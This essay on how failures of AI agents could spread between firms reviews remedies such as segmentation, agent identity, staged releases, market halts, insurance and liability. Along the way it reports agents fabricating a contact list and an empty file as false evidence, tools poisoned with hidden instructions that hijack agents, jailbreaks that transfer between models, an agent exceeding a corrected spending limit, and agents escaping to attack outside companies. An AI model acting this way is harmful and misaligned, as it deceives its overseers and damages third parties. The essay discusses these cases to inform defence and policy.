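Agents in other sectors could also respond to the same trigger at the same time. If thousands of agents charged batteries whenever the electricity price fell below the same level, they would cause a surge in demand. Varying that level between agents or staggering the charging should help, as similar measures did in Kohli's simulation. Hospitals and logistics firms could face something like a bank run if their agents all ordered the same scarce drug or part and emptied the warehouses.

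Other features are more specific to finance. Banks promise to repay on demand far more than they hold in cash, and when one investor sells, the value of other investors' holdings falls, which can force some of them to sell too. A hospital's patients can't all move to another hospital within minutes. But a central bank can create money to lend to a sound bank, and nobody can create electricity or hospital beds that way.

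## What would keep a failure from spreading, and who can act?

A deployer can stop its own agent, but it can't inspect a supplier's agent, withdraw a faulty model from other firms or halt a market. Reid and colleagues therefore sort the remedies into three tiers by who can apply them. In the first, one organisation governs every agent involved. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no common authority.

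A firm can move to a different tier without noticing. The procurement agent seems to belong to the first tier as long as people answer its emails. If a supplier sets up an agent to answer them, the firm is then dealing with a system it has never tested and doesn't control.

### Three failures and who could have stopped them

A failure from the first tier happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace run by the non-profit Sage. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Although people repeatedly told them it didn't, the agents searched for four days, and each lost more than eight hours of work before a person ended the search.

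Sage could have applied every remedy itself. The simplest would have been to label each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, so that an empty file made by an agent would not be mistaken for a real export. The group already included models from different companies, and this did not stop the error.

For the second tier, Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 in a marketplace. While the agent negotiates, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer could have prevented this by having the limit checked again before the purchase, but can't cancel the deal alone afterwards. Only the marketplace can give all its members a cooling-off period or require both sides to confirm the terms.

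In the third tier, an attacker alters a popular tool on a public server. The tool still returns correct data but adds hidden instructions, which reach agents at dozens of unconnected organisations. Each deployer can treat the tool's output as untrusted, but only the server's operator can remove the tool for everyone.

Reid and colleagues also want publishers to sign their tools cryptographically, so that an agent can check where a tool came from. But the LiteLLM attackers published with stolen credentials, and a signature gives little protection if the thief can also use the signing key. PyPI could stop new downloads but could not remove the copies that firms had already installed.

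### A second model or a manual fallback

A firm can keep a second model ready in case the first goes down, or have a second model check the first one's work. These uses need different kinds of independence.

To serve as a backup, the second model mainly needs to run on separate infrastructure. Suppose each of two models is down 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If both depend on a cloud service that is down 0.5% of the time, both are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

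A second model that checks an agent's actions needs different weaknesses from the agent's. Suppose a hidden message hijacks the procurement agent one time in 100, and a second model with the same failure rate must approve each payment. If their weaknesses were unrelated, both would fail one time in 10,000. But in Gray Swan's competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on others too. If half the attacks that hijacked the agent also worked on the second model, both would fail one time in 200, so the second model would only halve the risk.

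In that competition, attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A firm that uses a cheap model for routine work therefore gains more from adding a highly resistant checker than from adding a second cheap model from another company.

A second provider costs money even when it is idle, because the firm has to test its instructions on both models and repeat the tests when either changes. A second provider also gives attackers another target. If each provider has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes the firm's data, using both raises the chance of a leak to almost 4%. Using two providers helps a firm keep working but can make its data less safe. One compromise is to give the backup no data or credentials until the firm needs it, though switching then takes longer.

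A manual fallback avoids the weaknesses that models share, but it needs people who still know how to do the work. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour and leave fewer chances for people to step in. A firm could maintain the skills needed by having staff process, say, a tenth of invoices by hand. This costs wages every month, and an efficiency review may well recommend cutting it.

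Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps manage the electricity grid, and data centres need electricity. A grid operator's fallback must therefore work during a power cut, when it may be unable to reach any AI model.

### Barriers between firms

Segmentation between firms means giving each partner's agent a separate credential for a narrow set of records, and being able to disconnect one partner without disconnecting the others. Drift's customers could not protect the tokens that Drift stored for them, but tokens limited to sales leads would have exposed less than tokens that opened whole customer databases.

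A barrier also has to stop persuasive messages. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. If a supplier's agent can send only an order number, a date and an amount, it can't give the procurement agent reasons to skip an approval. Software can also reject a form with a missing field, whereas an agent reading free text may guess the missing information.

Two sides using the same form can still mean different things. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Firms have to agree on units and definitions as well as fields, which takes time and makes it harder to deal with new partners.

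### Identity and revocation across firms

When an agent misbehaves towards another firm, that firm needs to know whose agent it is and how to get the agent's access cancelled. Hugging Face knew neither until OpenAI came forward.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes records that follow an agent from one system to the next and show where it came from, what it had authority to do and the circumstances in which it acted. The paper also proposes that an agent's permission depend on its behaviour, so that a firm can withdraw permission when the agent starts acting strangely.

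This is easiest where one organisation already sets the rules. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks on both sides tell when an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Similarly, Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all of Drift's tokens together.

Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials on the open internet, so one operator can pass off many agents as independent. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people. A firm that trusted an agent because many others vouched for it could be relying on agents that one person controls.

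Revocation is even harder, because nobody can reliably tell every firm that a credential is no longer valid. Firms usually make credentials expire quickly instead, as they do internally. If credentials last an hour, 10,000 agents need 240,000 renewals a day. A common identity service would help contain attacks, but it would also add a new risk, because its failure would affect all its users at once.

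In September, two US House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Guidelines could help firms choose compatible systems but would not create an issuer.

### Releasing updates in stages

Only the model provider can control how quickly a new version reaches all its customers. In a staged release, the provider sends the update to a few customers first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million devices even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If only 1% of those devices had received it in that time, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

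A bad model update is harder to spot than a crashed computer. Suppose a provider with 10,000 business customers gives a new version to 100 of them for one day. If a fault in that version causes visible trouble at one firm in 50 each day, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 notices it (1 − 0.98^100). If it causes trouble at one firm in 5,000, the chance is 2%. The provider can improve these odds by extending the trial or running test tasks with known answers.

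Staged releases also delay security fixes for the customers at the end of the queue. If a provider offers dated versions, deployers can do some of the staging themselves by staying on the old version until they have tested the new one. This protection ends when the provider retires the old version. Retiring it for everyone on the same day brings back the common shock that staging was meant to avoid.

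### Halting a market

Breeden, of the Bank of England, has suggested market-wide halts as a defence against agents that all act at once. Reid and colleagues would extend the idea beyond finance. They imagine shoppers' agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer or energy company. The company responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the switch would slow the cycle, and the marketplace could pause switching if too many agents moved together.

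A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. At the start of January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause in stock trading after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped. Agents could react to an expected halt much faster than those investors did. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the trigger secret in some shared systems so that agents can't exploit it, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest firms to plan.

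An exchange can halt its own trading and a marketplace can pause its own sales, but nobody has the same power over agents that act across many platforms. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan a halt across platforms. They also found it unclear whether an operator who called one would be legally protected from claims over the interruption.

Another option is to stop the model itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of suspending their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN. Suspending a model could end a dangerous failure quickly but would also interrupt every service that relied on it. A narrower halt, such as blocking new payments above a certain size, would usually do less damage.

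### Joint exercises

Firms can find some weaknesses only by testing their agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments in which several organisations' agents interact, and exercises in which testers deliberately compromise one agent and check whether the problem spreads to the others.

Banks already rehearse cyberattacks together in exercises such as SIMEX, which the Bank of England runs for the whole sector. A version for agents might begin with a provider announcing that it has withdrawn a model. Each bank would report how long it could keep making payments and which other provider it would use. If most banks named the same one, that provider could say whether it had the capacity to take them on, which no bank could find out from its own plan.

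Such exercises take staff time and require competitors to reveal weaknesses to one another. There is little direct evidence of how much they reduce losses. Their clearest benefit is that participants can see whether a fallback works instead of assuming it does.

### Supervising critical suppliers

A small bank has little power to inspect a large technology company. The EU's DORA therefore lets European financial authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities can demand information, inspect the suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier, although this could cause the kind of interruption DORA is meant to prevent.

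The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, through which many firms access AI models. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing models. The authorities revise the list every year, so a financial firm should check the latest version.

Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but its Treasury must designate a supplier before regulators can use them. A parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated anyone.

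Reed and colleagues make the general case for extending regulation to suppliers. A regulated firm is supposed to manage the risks of its AI, but other companies often have the knowledge and control needed to do so. A supplier may keep a known weakness confidential, or a risk may appear only when several companies' products work together. DORA and the British regime address this problem for finance alone, so a hospital that depends on the same model would benefit only indirectly.

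### What insurance can cover

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistake. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so $130 million is enough to pay them in almost any year. A premium slightly above $10,000 per client covers the expected claims.

If one faulty model causes the losses, there is instead a 1% chance that all 10,000 clients claim in the same year. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to be sure of paying. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to pay them an extra $800 million a year. Each client's premium rises from about $10,000 to about $90,000, and many would not buy.

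An insurer can limit its exposure by capping its total payout, sharing the risk with other insurers or excluding it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. They let an insurer remove such claims from general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and some other harms to third parties. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, so their existence doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

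Some insurers, including the company behind AIUC-1, sell policies specifically for agents. A deployer should check whether each policy would cover a particular event. The procurement agent's mistaken payment, for example, might fall outside a cyber policy because nobody broke in, and outside a crime policy because nobody committed fraud.

Insurers' published loss scenarios mostly concern cloud services and cyberattacks. In 2018, the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. Insurers would pay about a fifth of that, $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. In a 2023 scenario, Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack disrupting a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Neither scenario models AI agents, and the cloud estimate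 predates most of today's dependence on AI. Still, they suggest that businesses and governments would bear most of the cost of a very large failure.

### Why a firm spends too little on prevention

Suppose a furniture maker's agent has a 10% chance a year of being hijacked. A hijacking would cost the maker $400,000 and then spread to its timber supplier, which would lose another $400,000. For $30,000 a year, the maker could cut the chance to 5%.

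The protection would save the maker an expected $20,000 (5% of $400,000), so the maker declines to spend $30,000 on it. But it would also save the supplier $20,000, so it is worth $40,000 to the two firms together. If the supplier faces the same choice about its own agent, neither firm buys protection, though each would be $10,000 a year better off if both did.

Two firms could solve this by contract, for example by splitting the cost. It is harder with 20 suppliers, because each would prefer the others to pay. The maker's protection would then be worth $420,000 a year to the whole group but still only $20,000 to the maker. Nagaraj and Lee show more generally that firms linked by contagion spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far their failures can spread. They see this as a reason for regulation. Their model assumes firms ignore harm to others,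 so contracts, reputation and the fear of lawsuits should make the real shortfall smaller.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can close the gap by making a firm pay for the harm it causes others. If the furniture maker had to compensate its supplier, it would spend the $30,000 on prevention because doing so would save it $40,000. This works only up to the amount the firm can pay. A small company whose agent caused $50 million of damage would go bankrupt, and the victims would bear most of the loss.

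It is often unclear who should pay when an agent causes harm. Reed and colleagues explain that the law does not hold a firm responsible for every failure of a machine it uses. Responsibility usually depends on whether the firm could foresee the harm and what precautions it took. An agent's behaviour can be hard to foresee. The model provider knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the firm deploying the agent may not know about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated firm and give its suppliers a share that reflects their knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

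In a case like the WorkOS breach, a court might have to consider the researcher whose agent escaped, the developers of the program and model the agent ran on, and WorkOS itself, which had left its tool exposed. All of them could have made the breach less likely. As similar cases accumulate, each of these parties will find it harder to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

Strict liability would avoid the argument about foresight by making a developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. In a commentary on a 2024 California bill, the Institute for Law & AI argues that this would lead developers to work out what makes a system safe instead of just meeting a regulator's checklist. It considers the threat to innovation the strongest objection, and answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete, because a developer would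 pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. It might therefore withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

Two proposals would change American law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create federal product-liability rules for AI. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

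The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would fit the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. It would be less useful when a deployer gives an agent too much access, because the developer can't control that choice. Neither proposal is law, and Congress would have to start again on any bill it hasn't passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027.

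### Resilience, and the risk of acting too early

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even if some models misbehave. The essay announces a new research organisation and does not estimate what resilience would cost or prevent.

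Uncertainty about how a failure would spread strengthens the case for resilience. Using several models helps against a bad update but does little when agents all react to the same news. A hospital that can treat patients for two days without its agents is protected in both situations, and also if a provider shuts down a model to stop an attack. Resilience is much less useful against a leak of medical records, which the hospital can't undo by continuing to work.

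Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to act now, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become too expensive. They compare today with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Reid and colleagues make the same argument about shared identity systems and emergency halts.

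Early rules could make a poor design permanent. A 2025 rule requiring a person to approve every command from a coding agent might have seemed prudent, but it would have legally tied firms to human approval and might have left them little reason to develop a better method. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automated check stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than people did.

Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying results instead of methods. They could require a payment company to be able to make urgent payments for a day without its main model, or to cut off any agent within five minutes, and then test whether it can. The company could then adopt better methods as they appeared. Such rules work better for fallbacks and revocation within a firm than for identity, because firms have to agree on one method before their systems can recognise each other's agents.
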